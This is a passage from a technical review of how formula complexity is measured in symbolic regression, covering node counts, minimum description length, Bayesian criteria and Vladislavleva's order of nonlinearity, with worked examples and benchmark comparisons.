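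Preparing the data can also move complexity out of the formula. Aldeia and colleagues report a size of 3 for −0.94·log P, a formula fitted to Henrietta Leavitt's observations of variable stars. That count is correct if the dataset supplies log P as an input. If it supplied P instead, the logarithm would add a fourth node.

Measures of size also differ in how they count constants. Aldeia's definition includes every constant and every multiplying weight, so 2·x + 3 has five nodes. In the system that Burlacu and colleagues use, each variable leaf carries its own coefficient, so 2·x is one leaf and the whole formula has three nodes. A constant counts as one node whether it is 2 or 163.992, but a measure based on description length can give the longer number a larger size.

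A node count does not always show how much freedom a formula has to fit the data. *Equality Graph Assisted Symbolic Regression* (2025) compares the best formulas that several programs found for one dataset. Two of the programs, Operon and Tiny-GP, tended to produce formulas with more adjustable constants than the best known formula needed.

### Simplifying before counting

Useless code such as x − x inflates a node count. Simplifying the formula before counting can remove such code, but algebra software does not always make formulas shorter. Multiplying out (a + b)·(c + d), for example, turns seven nodes into fifteen.

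Formulas can also be simplified using the training data, not just algebra. Aldeia tested a method that stores subtrees in a table, grouped by how similar their outputs are on the training data, and replaces each subtree with the smallest one in its group. In one run, it replaced max(x5², x0) with x5², because x5² was always the larger in that dataset. The shorter formula could give different answers on new data, so a formula's "simplified size" may depend on the data as well as on the formula.

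Aldeia compared runs with and without this method on six datasets, with 30 runs per dataset for each version. Surprisingly, the method did not significantly change the size of the final formulas. The median change was +2.4% when it worked from the leaves upwards and −2.1% when it worked from the root downwards. But scores on the recursive measure fell on five of the six datasets, and the median test error across paired runs fell by about 18% to 20%. Aldeia suggests that removing redundant code makes room for evolution to add more useful code. If so, node count would not reflect most of the benefit.

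### What benchmarks count

The main benchmark for symbolic regression is SRBench, which La Cava and colleagues published in 2021. It reports each model's size and its accuracy, which is usually measured by R², the share of the variation in the output that the model explains (1 is perfect). *Scaling Up Unbiased Search-based Symbolic Regression* (2025) objects that SRBench lets each method supply its own measure of complexity, so the scores can't be compared. The paper therefore simplifies every formula with SymPy, a Python library for algebra, and then counts the nodes.

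Aldeia and colleagues, who updated SRBench in 2025 to cover 25 methods, also convert every formula to SymPy's format, but they count the nodes without simplifying the formula first, apart from trivial steps such as merging constants. Their reason is that SymPy's simplification is unreliable and can make a model larger.

Converting a model to SymPy can change its size even without simplification. SymPy stores division as multiplication by a power of −1, which adds nodes. One formula in the updated benchmark, 0.34·m1/(0.83·m2 − 0.09/m1) + 1.13, has a published size of 16, but it has 13 nodes when counted as an ordinary tree with a division symbol. SymPy also lets addition take many inputs, which makes long sums smaller. Using one format for every method is a clear improvement on self-reported scores, but the sizes are comparable only with others counted in the same way.

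Researchers have not settled on one measure since then. *Random Symbolic Boosting* (2026) still follows the 2021 protocol and takes its competitors' results from the SRBench repository. The loose vocabulary Aldeia complains about adds to the confusion. Some papers report "parsimony" as the inverse of the number of terms, so a higher score means a simpler formula. A claim that one method finds simpler models than another means little unless both papers state what they counted.

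### Which count works best as a search objective?

The choice of measure also affects what evolution finds, because many systems select for a low complexity score as well as for accuracy. Burlacu and colleagues compared node count, expressional complexity and Kommenda's measure as selection criteria. They used four artificial problems and two real datasets, and repeated each set-up 50 times. Each run had a population of 1,000 trees, with at most 50 nodes per tree, and lasted up to 500 generations.

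Burlacu and colleagues ran each measure with two search algorithms. NSGA-II favours models that no other model dominates and is designed to keep them spread out along the Pareto front. MOEA/D splits the task into many smaller ones, each with a different balance between the objectives. They ranked 19 set-ups, including combinations of objectives and ordinary genetic programming, by accuracy on test data (1 is best). The table also shows the median test R² on Poly-10, an artificial problem where the results varied especially widely.

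| Objective besides accuracy | Average rank, NSGA-II | Average rank, MOEA/D | Poly-10 R², NSGA-II | Poly-10 R², MOEA/D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Node count | 14 | 11 | 0.468 | 0.817 |
| Expressional complexity | 13 | 9 | 0.519 | 0.803 |
| Kommenda's measure | 11 | 12 | 0.732 | 0.521 |

Ordinary genetic programming, with accuracy as its only objective, had an average rank of 16 and an R² of 0.499 on Poly-10. All three complexity measures ranked better than this, but none was best under both algorithms. On Poly-10, Kommenda's measure did much better than the others under NSGA-II and much worse under MOEA/D. The true formula for Poly-10 is a sum of products, to which Kommenda's rules give a low complexity score, but that can't explain why the order reversed between the two algorithms.

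Selecting for small trees can also fill the population with tiny, nearly identical ones. Burlacu and colleagues therefore added diversity as a third objective, which rewards a tree for differing from the rest of the population. This helped more than changing the size measure did. Under NSGA-II, adding diversity improved the average rank from 14 to 5 for node count and from 13 to 6 for expressional complexity. They conclude that expressional complexity is the more effective of these two measures. With diversity, it ranked better than node count under MOEA/D (8 versus 11), but slightly worse under NSGA-II.

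The choice of measure had a clearer effect on the kind of formula produced. Under NSGA-II, the models on the final fronts averaged 19.2 nodes when the objective was node count, 18.8 when it was expressional complexity and 20.7 when it was Kommenda's measure. Their average scores on Kommenda's measure were 134.7, 81.8 and 4.0 respectively, apparently on a logarithmic scale. Selecting for node count gave formulas about as long as selecting for Kommenda's measure did, but with far more nesting of functions such as sines and exponentials.

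## How does description length weigh size against accuracy?

The minimum description length principle, which Jorma Rissanen proposed in 1978, measures a model's size and error in the same unit. The best model is the one that gives the shortest complete description of the data, so a larger formula is justified only if it reduces the error by more than it adds in size. A node count measures only size. A Pareto front considers both size and accuracy, but as *Constraining dark matter halo profiles with symbolic regression* (2025) points out, it gives a set of good functions without ranking them.

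### A message in two parts

Imagine a sender who has to transmit a list of measured outputs to a receiver who already knows the inputs. The sender could transmit every number in full, but it is often shorter to send a formula and then a correction for each measurement. The receiver works out the formula's predictions and adds the corrections. The length of the whole message is

L(data) = L(model) + L(data given model).

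The corrections take up bits because the formula can't predict the noise. Suppose the measurements are whole numbers and a formula's errors are spread evenly from −8 to 7. There are 16 possible corrections, so each one takes four bits. A better formula, with errors spread evenly from −2 to 1, needs only two bits per correction. Over 100 measurements this saves 200 bits, so the better formula is worth sending if it is less than 200 bits longer. Once only noise is left, though, a formula can shorten the corrections only by storing the noise itself. An overfitted formula does this, which moves bits from the corrections to the formula.

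Small errors are usually more common than large ones. In Claude Shannon's information theory, the most efficient code uses log₂(1/p) bits for an outcome with probability p, so common corrections get short codes. Nobody sends the message, so only its length matters, and that length can include fractions of a bit.

### A worked example

Suppose there are eight permitted symbols, so that each node takes three bits, and ignore the bits needed for constants for now. A 5-node formula takes 15 bits and a 15-node formula takes 45. The larger formula must therefore shorten the corrections by at least 30 bits to make up the difference.

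To turn this into a statement about accuracy, assume that the errors follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution whose spread matches the formula's own mean squared error. The corrections for m data points then take

(m/2) × log₂(mean squared error) bits,

plus an amount that is the same for every formula. Halving the mean squared error saves half a bit per data point. To save 30 bits, the larger formula must divide the error by 2^(60/m):

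| Data points | Cut in mean squared error that justifies ten more nodes |
|---|---|
| 20 | 87.5% |
| 100 | 34% |
| 1,000 | 4% |
| 10,000 | 0.4% |

If the small formula has an error of 10, the large one needs an error below about 6.6 to give a shorter description with 100 data points, but only below about 9.6 with 1,000. This is because the sender transmits the formula once, while a more accurate formula shortens the message a little for every data point. Description length therefore allows larger formulas as the data accumulate, which a fixed limit on size does not. It also doesn't require a perfect fit, unlike the simplest counting bound.

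### First uses in genetic programming

Quinlan and Rivest (1989), in *Inferring Decision Trees Using the Minimum Description Length Principle*, applied the idea to non-evolved decision trees. A decision tree predicts a class, so the corrections are a list of the examples it gets wrong. If the sender and receiver both know the number of errors, saying which 5 of 100 examples are wrong takes about 26 bits, because there are about 75 million ways to choose them. For 10 errors it takes about 44 bits. A tree that makes 5 errors instead of 10 can therefore be about 18 bits longer and still have the same total description length.

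*Genetic Programming Using a Minimum Description Length Principle* (Iba, de Garis and Sato, 1994) introduced description length to genetic programming as a fitness score, adding the bits needed to encode a tree to the bits needed to encode the data given that tree. Until then, users had mostly controlled growth by setting a maximum depth or number of nodes, and evaluating large trees often took most of the computing time. Iba and colleagues started with evolved decision trees, then used the same kind of score in STROGANOFF, their system for evolving trees of polynomials. They reported that STROGANOFF generalised better than the usual neural networks on pattern recognition problems.

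That comparison doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the fitness score. A note on the chapter in William Langdon's bibliography of genetic programming raises the possibility that the nature of the trees, which are never worse than their component trees, mattered more.

In 1995 Zhang and Mühlenbein proposed a class of fitness functions with the form

fitness = error + α × complexity,

where a lower score is better and α sets how much accuracy a given amount of size is worth. They derived this form from Bayesian model comparison. With a fixed α, a value that is too high can fill the population with tiny trees before it has found anything accurate, while one that is too low does little against bloat. Zhang and Mühlenbein's method instead adjusts α automatically during the run, so the same tree can have a different fitness early and late in the search. The aim was to evolve small models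 without losing the diversity that the population needs to become accurate. They reported that it worked on benchmark tasks and on a real medical diagnosis problem, for which they evolved neural networks that combine sums and products.

### Adding the cost of constants

The worked example left out the constants, which are awkward because a real number can have endless digits. A system called AI Feynman dealt with this by giving every constant the same fixed precision. Bartlett, Desmond and Ferreira (2022), in *Exhaustive Symbolic Regression*, object that this makes the cost of constants essentially arbitrary. They set the precision of each constant from the data instead. Their description length is

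L = −log(likelihood) + k·log(n) + Σ log(c) − (p/2)·log(3) + Σ [½·log(I) + log|θ|].

The logarithms are natural, so the unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits. The terms are as follows:

- **−log(likelihood)** is the cost of the corrections. The likelihood is the probability of the data given the formula with its best-fitting constants.
- **k·log(n)** is the cost of the tree, where k is the number of nodes and n is the number of different symbols in the formula. With eight symbols, each node costs log(8) = 2.08 nats, or three bits as before.
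- **Σ log(c)** is the cost of any fixed whole numbers that appear when the program simplifies a formula, such as the 2 when x + x becomes 2·x.
- **The remaining terms** are the cost of the p adjustable constants, each written θ.

The last two terms of the formula come from choosing how precisely to send each adjustable constant. Sending a constant θ rounded to the nearest multiple of Δ takes log(|θ|/Δ) nats, plus log(2) for the sign. A larger Δ shortens this part of the message but worsens the fit, which lengthens the corrections by about I·Δ²/24 on average. Here I is the Fisher information, which measures how sharply the fit worsens as the constant moves away from its best value. The total length is smallest when Δ = √(12/I), and substituting this into the length of the constant's part of the message gives the two terms.

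The Fisher information is large when a small change in the constant alters the predictions a lot relative to the noise. Such a constant must be encoded more precisely, which adds to the description length. Two formulas with identical trees can therefore have different description lengths, and so can one formula on two datasets. Bartlett and colleagues nevertheless list as a possible limitation that the measure is purely structural and allows highly non-linear behaviour. That is true of the tree's code length, but the constants' code length depends on how the function behaves.

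Description length doesn't resolve their worry about non-linear behaviour, because the Fisher information measures sensitivity to the constants, not to the inputs. A node count misses the wild oscillations of sin(αx), and the constants' term penalises them only slightly if the Fisher information stays the same. Raising α from 1 to 1,000 makes the curve oscillate a thousand times as fast, but then adds only log(1,000), or about 6.9 nats. That is about ten bits, or a little more than three nodes in the worked example.

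### An example from cosmology

Bartlett and colleagues tried their measure on 32 measurements of how fast the universe was expanding at different times. Their program doesn't evolve formulas. It goes through every formula of one variable with up to ten nodes, about 5.2 million in this case, and fits the constants of each distinct one. The input x is one plus the redshift (a measure of how much the universe has expanded since the light set out), and the output is the square of the expansion rate. In the standard model of cosmology, the formula is θ0 + θ1·x³, with one term for dark energy and one for matter. All the costs below are in nats:

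| Rank | Formula | Corrections | Tree | Constants | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | θ0·x² | 8.36 | 5.49 | 2.53 | 16.39 |
| 2 | θ0^(x^θ1) | 7.97 | 5.49 | 5.24 | 18.70 |
| 4 | θ0·x^θ1 | 8.35 | 6.93 | 5.08 | 20.36 |
| 39 | θ0 + θ1·x³ | 7.28 | 12.48 | 3.76 | 23.51 |

The first and fourth formulas are nearly the same curve. Letting the exponent vary changes it from 2 to 2.03, which shortens the corrections by 0.01 nats but lengthens the rest of the message by about 4 nats. The best value for the constant in the top formula is 3,883, but encoding it in 2.53 nats corresponds to rounding it to the nearest 620 or so, which is as precisely as the measurements determine it.

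The standard formula fits better than the top one by only about 1 nat, while its tree and constants take about 8 nats more to describe. Its lower rank is not evidence against the standard model, because with few or noisy data the shortest description can be simpler than the process that generated the data. When Bartlett and colleagues generated artificial data from the standard formula, they found that it would need about 1,000 measurements to rank first with today's typical error of 20%, but only ten with errors of 5%.

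In a later review, *(Exhaustive) Symbolic Regression and model selection by minimum description length*, Desmond (2025) reports that the method also found many functions superior to the standard ones for the behaviour of gravity in galaxies and the early inflation of the universe. The cosmology example suggests reading "superior" cautiously, because the functions describe the available data more economically but are not necessarily better physics.

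### The Bayesian relatives

The Bayesian information criterion, or BIC, is an older and simpler way to weigh size against accuracy. Halved, so that it is in the same units as the description length, it is

−log(likelihood) + (p/2)·log(m),

where p is again the number of adjustable constants and m is the number of data points. With 100 data points, each constant costs about 3.3 bits. If the 15-node formula in the worked example had three more constants than the 5-node one, this would add 10 bits to the 30 it already has to save, and the required cut in error would rise from 34% to about 43%. The description length contains a similar cost, because the Fisher information grows in proportion to the amount of data.

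BIC alone would count only those 10 bits and require a cut of just 13%, since it ignores the extra nodes. *Guiding Multi-Objective Genetic Programming with Description Length Improves Symbolic Regression Solutions* (Kronberger, Olivetti de França and colleagues, 2026) explains why this is a problem for evolved formulas. Evolution can improve the fit by wrapping a variable in a sine or adding another input, and BIC applies no extra penalty if the change adds no constant.

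Full Bayesian model selection, which favoured the straight line over the curve earlier, multiplies each formula's prior probability by the evidence, which is the probability of the data averaged over the possible values of the constants. Taking negative logarithms turns this product into a sum with the same form as a two-part message. Adding three bits per node, for example, is equivalent to dividing a formula's prior probability by eight for each node. *Priors for symbolic regression* (2023) discusses description length in these terms. Under this interpretation, the gap of 7.12 nats in the cosmology example makes the top formula about 1,200 times as probable as the standard one, but only if we accept the priors built into the code.

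A Bayesian also doesn't have to choose a single formula. *Bayesian symbolic regression* (2025) points out that the probabilities of all the formulas can be used together to answer other questions, such as how likely the output is to exceed some value at a given input.

A very wide prior on a formula's constants lowers the evidence for the formula, however good it is. Fractional Bayes factors avoid this problem by using a small part of the information in the data to set the prior and the rest to compare the formulas. Geoffrey Bomarito and colleagues proposed using them in genetic programming in 2022 to reduce bloat and overfitting. Kronberger and colleagues set the fraction at 1/√m for m data points, which is 10% for 100 points and about 3% for 1,000.

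Kronberger and colleagues compared these criteria on 34 artificial and real problems, with 100 runs on each. Evolution selected for accuracy and small size, and each criterion then picked one formula from the same Pareto front. They also adapted the description length to evolved formulas, which often contain several constants with overlapping effects, and added a penalty for the tree's complexity to BIC. The table shows the median R² on test data for one artificial problem with ten inputs. A negative R² means that the formula predicts worse than always predicting the average output.

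| Training points | BIC | BIC plus cost of tree | Fractional Bayes factor | Description length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | −1.63 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| 100 | 0.72 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| 200 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 1,000 | 0.996 | 0.995 | 0.995 | 0.995 |

Across all the problems, the paper estimates a 73% chance that description length picks a more accurate formula than BIC. Against the other two criteria the chance is about 52%, which the paper treats as a tie. Description length and those two criteria all include a penalty for the formula's tree structure and differ only in how they treat the constants. So the gain over BIC seems to come from penalising structure, and the elaborate calculation of each constant's precision added little to accuracy.

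Description length worked less well as the fitness score. The population quickly filled with short formulas that fitted poorly, a problem Zhang and Mühlenbein designed their adaptive weight to avoid. Kronberger and colleagues recommend evolving for accuracy and length as separate objectives, then using description length only to choose from the resulting front.

Soltani, Kronberger and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Study of Model Selection Criteria for Symbolic Regression*, tested whether model selection criteria could recognise a correct formula. For each of seven known formulas, they made 100 altered versions that fitted 100 noisy data points better than the original. Ranking by training error put the true formula at position 62 on average. BIC put it at 6.0 and description length at 5.1, a small difference given that only seven formulas were tested. On one of the seven, description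 length seemed too strict, ranking some accurate but larger formulas too low.

These problems are artificial, and their noise is Gaussian, as the calculations assume. Soltani and colleagues mention a study by Fitria Ramlan and colleagues, also from 2026, in which no criterion was reliable across 20 real datasets, and suggest that the assumptions about noise may not have suited those data. For example, if a few measurements are wildly wrong, a Gaussian code makes their corrections extremely long, and a formula can shorten the message by fitting those measurements more closely.

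### Does the result depend on the code?

As with the counting argument, the main objection is that the result depends on the chosen code. In the worked example, a code for 64 symbols instead of 8 would use six bits per node. The ten extra nodes would then take 60 bits, and with 100 data points the larger formula would need to cut the error by 56% instead of 34%.

In the cosmology results, the tree for θ0^(x^θ1) has a shorter code than the tree for the ordinary power law θ0·x^θ1, although most readers would probably find the power law simpler. Both have five nodes, but the first uses only three different symbols (power, constant and x), while the second also needs multiplication. Bartlett and colleagues acknowledge that their encoding treats all operations equally and that a more efficient one would give common operations shorter codes. They also don't count the information needed to tell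 the receiver which symbols the formula uses. Kronberger and colleagues changed the encoding again by leaving constants out of the node count, partly because this slightly improved performance.

Some of these choices matter very little. Bartlett and colleagues' program built x³ as x·x·x, which gives the standard cosmological formula nine nodes. Writing it as a power reduces the count to seven but moves the formula only from 39th to 38th place.

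A more general reply comes from Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a given dataset. Any general-purpose programming language can run programs written in another if it has a translator, so switching languages adds at most the length of the translator, which is the same for all data. As the dataset grows, this fixed amount becomes small compared with how much a better model shortens the corrections. Similarly, in the worked example with 10,000 data points, the two codes require cuts of 0.4% and 0.8%, a difference that would rarely affect the choice.

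This reply is much weaker for small datasets. The theory doesn't give the translator's length for a particular pair of languages, and even a 1,000-bit translator would far exceed the 30-bit difference between the two formulas. An analyst with 100 measurements can't assume that a different reasonable code would rank the formulas the same way.

No program can compute Kolmogorov complexity for all data. If one could, a slightly longer program could search all strings and print the first whose complexity is more than a million bits. If that longer program were 10,000 bits long, it would be a 10,000-bit description of a string that has no description shorter than a million bits, which is a contradiction. The length of any program that outputs the data is an upper bound on their complexity, but there is no general way to rule out a shorter program. Practical methods therefore use restricted codes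 such as k·log(n), which are easy to compute but depend on the analyst's choice of symbols.

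## Can a formula's smoothness be estimated from its parts?

Node counts and code lengths hardly change when the α in sin(αx) grows. To capture the faster oscillation, a measure has to account for the range of values passed to the sine. One way is to find the lowest degree of polynomial that can approximate the function well over that range. A polynomial's degree is its highest power. A polynomial of degree n turns at most n − 1 times, so a straight line (degree 1) never turns and a parabola (degree 2) turns once.

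Vladislavleva turned this idea into a score, the order of nonlinearity, in a 2008 thesis. Vladislavleva, Smits and den Hertog published a journal version, *Order of Nonlinearity as a Complexity Measure*, in 2009. The score had to be quick enough to compute for every model during a run, and high for any model whose output bends sharply. Fitting a polynomial to a whole formula was too slow, especially with several inputs, so the program fits polynomials only to single operations and combines their degrees, working from the leaves of the tree to the root.

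### The rules

| Part of the formula | Score |
|---|---|
| Constant | 0 |
| Variable | 1 |
| Addition, subtraction | The larger of the inputs' scores |
| Multiplication | Sum of the inputs' scores |
| Function of one input, such as sine | Input's score × degree needed to imitate the function on the range it receives |
| Division | Numerator's score + (denominator's score × degree needed to imitate 1/x on the denominator's range) |

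These rules follow the way degrees behave in ordinary algebra. Adding x² to x⁵ gives a polynomial of degree 5, multiplying them gives degree 7, and substituting x² for x in x⁵ gives degree 10. Adding a constant to an expression or multiplying it by a constant leaves its score unchanged. A sum of four variables scores 1 however the tree arranges the additions, so the measure avoids the problem that expressional complexity has with long sums.

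Sine has no degree, so the program looks for the lowest-degree polynomial P that stays close to it. P is close enough if |f(x) − P(x)| ≤ ε at every one of a set of evenly spaced points from a to b, with 20 points per unit of range and a minimum of 500. The program builds P from Chebyshev polynomials, a standard family that starts with T₀ = 1 and T₁ = x and continues with Tₙ₊₁ = 2x·Tₙ − Tₙ₋₁. The best polynomial of a given degree is hard to find, but a Chebyshev approximation is quick to compute and nearly as good. A 2004 version of the measure used least-squares fits, which can break down at high degrees.

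The precision ε was 0.0001 in the thesis's experiments and 0.000001 in several of its worked examples. If even a polynomial of degree 100 doesn't reach this precision, the program assigns the maximum score of 10,000. If a node's output varies by less than 10⁻¹⁵, the node gets its input's score.

Finding the ranges takes almost no extra computation because the search already evaluates every subtree on the training data. The program takes the smallest and largest outputs as the ends of each subtree's range. This range can miss a peak that lies between two data points, and the same formula can have different scores on different datasets.

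### Some worked scores

For example, in sin(x1·x2), x1 might range from 0 to 1 and x2 from 2 to 4. Each variable scores 1, so the product scores 2, and its values range from 0 to 4. The next step is to find the polynomial degree needed to approximate sine on that range.

The thesis's appendix gives a bound that answers this. If the nth derivative of a function never exceeds M in size, a Chebyshev approximation of degree n − 1 is off by at most

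M × (b − a)ⁿ / (n! × 2²ⁿ⁻¹).

The derivatives of sine never exceed 1, and b − a is 4, so the bound simplifies to 2/n!. With degree 8 this is about 5.5 millionths, and with degree 9 it is about 0.55 millionths. Degree 9 therefore meets a precision of one millionth, and the formula scores 2 × 9 = 18. At the looser precision used in the experiments, degree 7 is enough and the score drops to 14.

The same rules give sin(αx) a much higher score when α is large. With x between 0 and 4 and a precision of one millionth, the score is 9 when α is 1 and 10,000 when α is 1,000. The second score is so high because the sine goes through more than 600 full waves, and a polynomial of degree 100 has far too few turns to match them.

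Approximating division takes a polynomial of much higher degree when the denominator comes close to zero. At a precision of 0.0001, 1/x needs degree 5 between 1 and 2, about 25 between 0.1 and 2, and well over 100 between 0.001 and 2. If the denominator's range includes zero, no polynomial can reach that precision. The required degree is therefore useful in a search meant to avoid models with extreme outputs, because dividing by something close to zero is one of the easiest ways for a short formula to produce them.

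### Where the score and the function part company

For nested functions, the score is usually much higher than the degree that the whole formula needs. The thesis gives these values for x between 0 and 4, again with a precision of one millionth:

| Formula | Degree that is enough | Order of nonlinearity |
|---|---|---|
| sin(x) | 9 | 9 |
| exp(x) | 10 | 10 |
| exp(sin(x)) | 17 | 63 |
| sin(exp(x)) | 76 | 430 |

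In the last row, exp(x) scores 10 and produces values from 1 to about 55. Sine needs degree 43 on that range, so the estimate for sin(exp(x)) is 10 × 43 = 430. Substituting a polynomial of degree 10 into one of degree 43 gives a polynomial of degree 430, but most of its high powers contribute almost nothing, and a different polynomial of degree 76 is accurate enough.

The score still puts the two nested formulas in the right order. Node count and Kommenda's recursive rule can't, since both formulas have three nodes and a Kommenda score of 16. But the score doesn't guarantee the right order. The formula log(exp(x)) equals x, a straight line, yet it scores in the hundreds because the logarithm receives values from 1 to 55.

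Formulas that compute the same function can thus have different scores. In the thesis's example, x²/x², x/x and 1 all equal 1 for x between 1 and 2. The constant scores 0, and x/x scores 6, with 1 from the numerator and 1 × 5 from the denominator. The thesis gives x²/x² a score of 12, or 2 + 2 × 5. Strictly applied, the rules give 18, because the denominator x² runs from 1 to 4, where 1/x needs degree 8.

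Vladislavleva accepts both the overestimates and the dependence on how the formula is written. The score is used only to compare models, so she regards it as a relative measure, not an estimate of the true degree. She also wants x²/x² to score worse than the constant 1, to push evolution towards simplified expressions and away from needless calculations that lose numerical precision. The search also treats every subtree as a candidate model, and computing the score from the leaves up gives all of their scores in one pass.

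These are sensible reasons for a selection rule, but they mean the order of nonlinearity is only partly a behavioural measure. The thesis calls it a characteristic of the genotype. It also doesn't reliably penalise useless code. The nine-node tree (x + x·x) + (x − x) scores 2, the same as x + x·x, because a sum takes the larger of its inputs' scores. Evolution can add any number of terms to a formula without raising its score, provided that none is more nonlinear than what is already there.

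### The 2008 experiment

Vladislavleva tested the measure as a selection objective on nine problems. Eight used artificial data from known formulas, and the ninth, Tower, had 5,000 records from an industrial distillation tower. Every run minimised prediction error and a second objective, which differed across three conditions. The first used expressional complexity, the summed size of all the subtrees, and the second used the order of nonlinearity. The third switched between the two at every generation, which avoided sorting models on three objectives at once.

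She ran each condition 50 times on each problem, with a population of 100 models and 250 or 500 generations. Each run ended with an archive of 50 models, giving 2,500 final models per condition and problem.

The test data extended slightly beyond the training range. In the Kotanchek problem, for example, the training set was 100 random points with both inputs between 0.3 and 4, and the test grid ran from −0.2 to 4.2. A model counts as a failure in the table if its root mean squared error on the test data was infinite, undefined or at least 100. "Size" means expressional complexity, and "order" means the order of nonlinearity.

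| Problem | Failures: size | Failures: order | Failures: alternating | Mean expressional complexity: size | Order | Alternating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kotanchek | 30% | 7% | 10% | 106 | 243 | 115 |
| Salustowicz | 36% | 28% | 19% | 112 | 195 | 132 |
| Salustowicz2D | 47% | 20% | 23% | 97 | 226 | 100 |
| UBall5D | 45% | 18% | 14% | 141 | 255 | 93 |
| RatPol3D | 15% | 5% | 10% | 105 | 262 | 123 |
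| SineCosine | 26% | 17% | 19% | 133 | 348 | 155 |
| Ripple | 26% | 7% | 8% | 99 | 250 | 130 |
| RatPol2D | 55% | 15% | 24% | 109 | 241 | 118 |
| Tower | 19% | 10% | 15% | 85 | 258 | 113 |

Selecting on the order of nonlinearity gave fewer failures than selecting on size in all nine problems. But the models were larger, with more than twice the average expressional complexity on seven of the nine. This is consistent with the measure not penalizing extra terms in sums, and Vladislavleva reports that these models consisted mostly of additions, subtractions and multiplications. Alternating between the objectives kept most of the benefit, and the models were usually only a little larger than those from selecting on size. She was surprised that such a crude method worked.

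The thesis describes selection on the order of nonlinearity as having the lowest failure rate throughout, but by its own figures alternation failed less often on Salustowicz (19% against 28%) and UBall5D (14% against 18%).

The exceptions are larger among the most accurate models of each run, for which the thesis counts only infinite or undefined errors as failures. On Salustowicz, selecting on size gave the lowest failure rate, 24%, compared with 28% for the order of nonlinearity and 34% for alternation. On UBall5D, alternation had the lowest rate, 32%, compared with 42% for the order of nonlinearity and 66% for size. The order of nonlinearity had the lowest rate on each of the other seven problems.

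The maximum score may explain much of the Salustowicz result. Even when the search was minimising the order of nonlinearity, the most accurate models on that problem had a mean score of 9,604, so nearly all of them must have been at the limit of 10,000. Selection can't distinguish a fairly jagged model from an extremely jagged one if both have the same score. The target function itself scores only about 70 under the rules, so evolution evidently found other formulas that fitted the training points.

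Vladislavleva reports very small p-values for the comparisons between sets of 2,500 models. These overstate the certainty, because the 50 models in one archive come from the same run and often share ancestors, so they are not independent results. Comparing only the best model from each run avoids this problem. In that comparison, selecting on the order of nonlinearity gave a significantly lower mean test error than selecting on size for seven of the nine problems, but not for Salustowicz or Tower. Alternation beat selection on size for only one problem, UBall5D. The journal abstract's claim that the new measure "strongly outperforms" the old one on all nine problems holds for the whole archives but not for the best models.

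The benefit also came mainly from avoiding models that failed on the test data. The three conditions fitted the training data about equally well. On Kotanchek, the best models with a test error below 100 had almost the same median error in each condition (0.075, 0.072 and 0.069). On SineCosine, the median improved from 17.9 when models were selected by size to 3.5 when they were selected by order of nonlinearity. On UBall5D it rose from 0.28 to 0.64, but so many of the size-selected models had failed that the two groups are hard to compare.

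Some of the failures probably had little to do with jagged curves. A single infinite output makes a model's whole test error infinite. In the eight artificial problems, all the training inputs were positive, but the test data included negative ones, and the search could use fractional powers. One of the evolved formulas in the thesis contains x1 to the power 1.185, which has no real value when x1 is negative. Fractional powers and divisions are hard to approximate with polynomials near zero, so the order of nonlinearity discourages them. An engineer would want to avoid these failures too, but checking a formula for invalid operations is a more direct way to do it.

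### Use since 2009

Later researchers have mostly described the measure and then selected on something else, partly because the measure takes so much computation. Checking a single polynomial takes at least 500 points, five times as many as the whole Kotanchek training set, and the program may have to try many degrees for each node. In *Complexity Measures for Multi-Objective Symbolic Regression*, Kommenda, Beham and colleagues (2021) accept that the order of nonlinearity expresses complexity rather accurately, but call it "computationally expensive" and leave it out of their tests. Burlacu and colleagues also summarise the 2009 results and then test other measures. Expressional complexity, by contrast, was already in at least two commercial systems when Vladislavleva wrote her thesis.

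Kommenda's recursive rule uses fixed penalties in place of polynomial degrees. This makes it fast, but it ignores the range of inputs each function receives. If α is stored as a constant, sin(αx) scores 8 whether α is 1 or 1,000.

The recursive rule takes less computation than the original measure, but it did not reliably give the same protection against large test errors. Two of Kommenda and colleagues' benchmarks are the Kotanchek and Salustowicz functions under other names. On these two, the most accurate models from runs using the recursive rule had average normalised test errors of 5.5 and 0.82, compared with 0.05 and 0.02 for runs using node count. The errors varied enormously between runs, so a few very inaccurate models may account for most of the gap, but the original measure was meant to prevent such models.

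Other papers use simpler ways to detect roughness. Azad and Ryan (2011), in *Variance based Selection to Improve Test Set Performance in Genetic Programming*, describe the Chebyshev method but use the variance of a model's outputs instead, which takes much less computation. *TSGP-2* (2026) estimates how linear a problem is by fitting a linear model to its output values.

Another objection concerns the measure's purpose. *Shape Arithmetic Expressions* (2024) grants that nonlinearity may matter for how well a model generalises, but finds it "not clear how it aids in model understanding". The 2009 abstract claims better interpretability for the alternating method. The thesis supports this with example formulas and the suggestion that an engineer would find the longer, less nonlinear ones more convincing, but it does not test this on engineers.

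The idea recently returned in a different form in *Relocating Nonlinearity* (Le, 2026). The paper defines the order of a function as the lowest degree of any polynomial that approximates it with a squared error below a set fraction of the function's variance. The definition applies to the function as a whole, so x²/x², x/x and 1 all have order 0. Multiplying the outputs by 1,000 doesn't change the order, because the tolerance is relative. Le uses the order to study target functions and evolved programs, not to select models.

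Le's main experiments used inputs that were always +1 or −1. Because x² is then always 1, squares disappear and a standard calculation gives the order exactly. The targets were products of one to six inputs, so their orders ranged from one to six. Each evolved program passed its output to a second model, which made the final prediction. When the second model could only rescale and shift that output, every successful program had the same order as the target. When it was a combination of decision trees, programs of order two or three were enough even for the harder targets. Reading the evolved formula alone would then give a misleading idea of how nonlinear the full prediction is.

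This exactness disappears with ordinary continuous measurements. In Le's example, √x has order two if the permitted error is 1% of the variance and order eight if it is 0.01%. At 0.0001%, Le finds no order. An analyst ranking formulas this way still has to choose a tolerance, much as one using description length has to choose a code.

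## How is smoothness measured from a model's outputs?

The order of nonlinearity can give different scores to formulas that compute the same function, because it works through each formula piece by piece. The alternative is to run the model on the data and score its outputs, which don't depend on how the formula is written.

### Adding up the changes in slope

*Measuring bloat, overfitting and functional complexity in genetic programming* (Vanneschi, Castelli and Silva, 2010) introduced the best-known score of this kind, which later papers call slope-based complexity. It is inspired by curvature, the degree to which a curve bends away from a straight line, but it needs only the outputs at the data points. Calculating curvature exactly takes first and second derivatives, which would be slow for a whole population, and some evolved functions have corners where no derivative exists.

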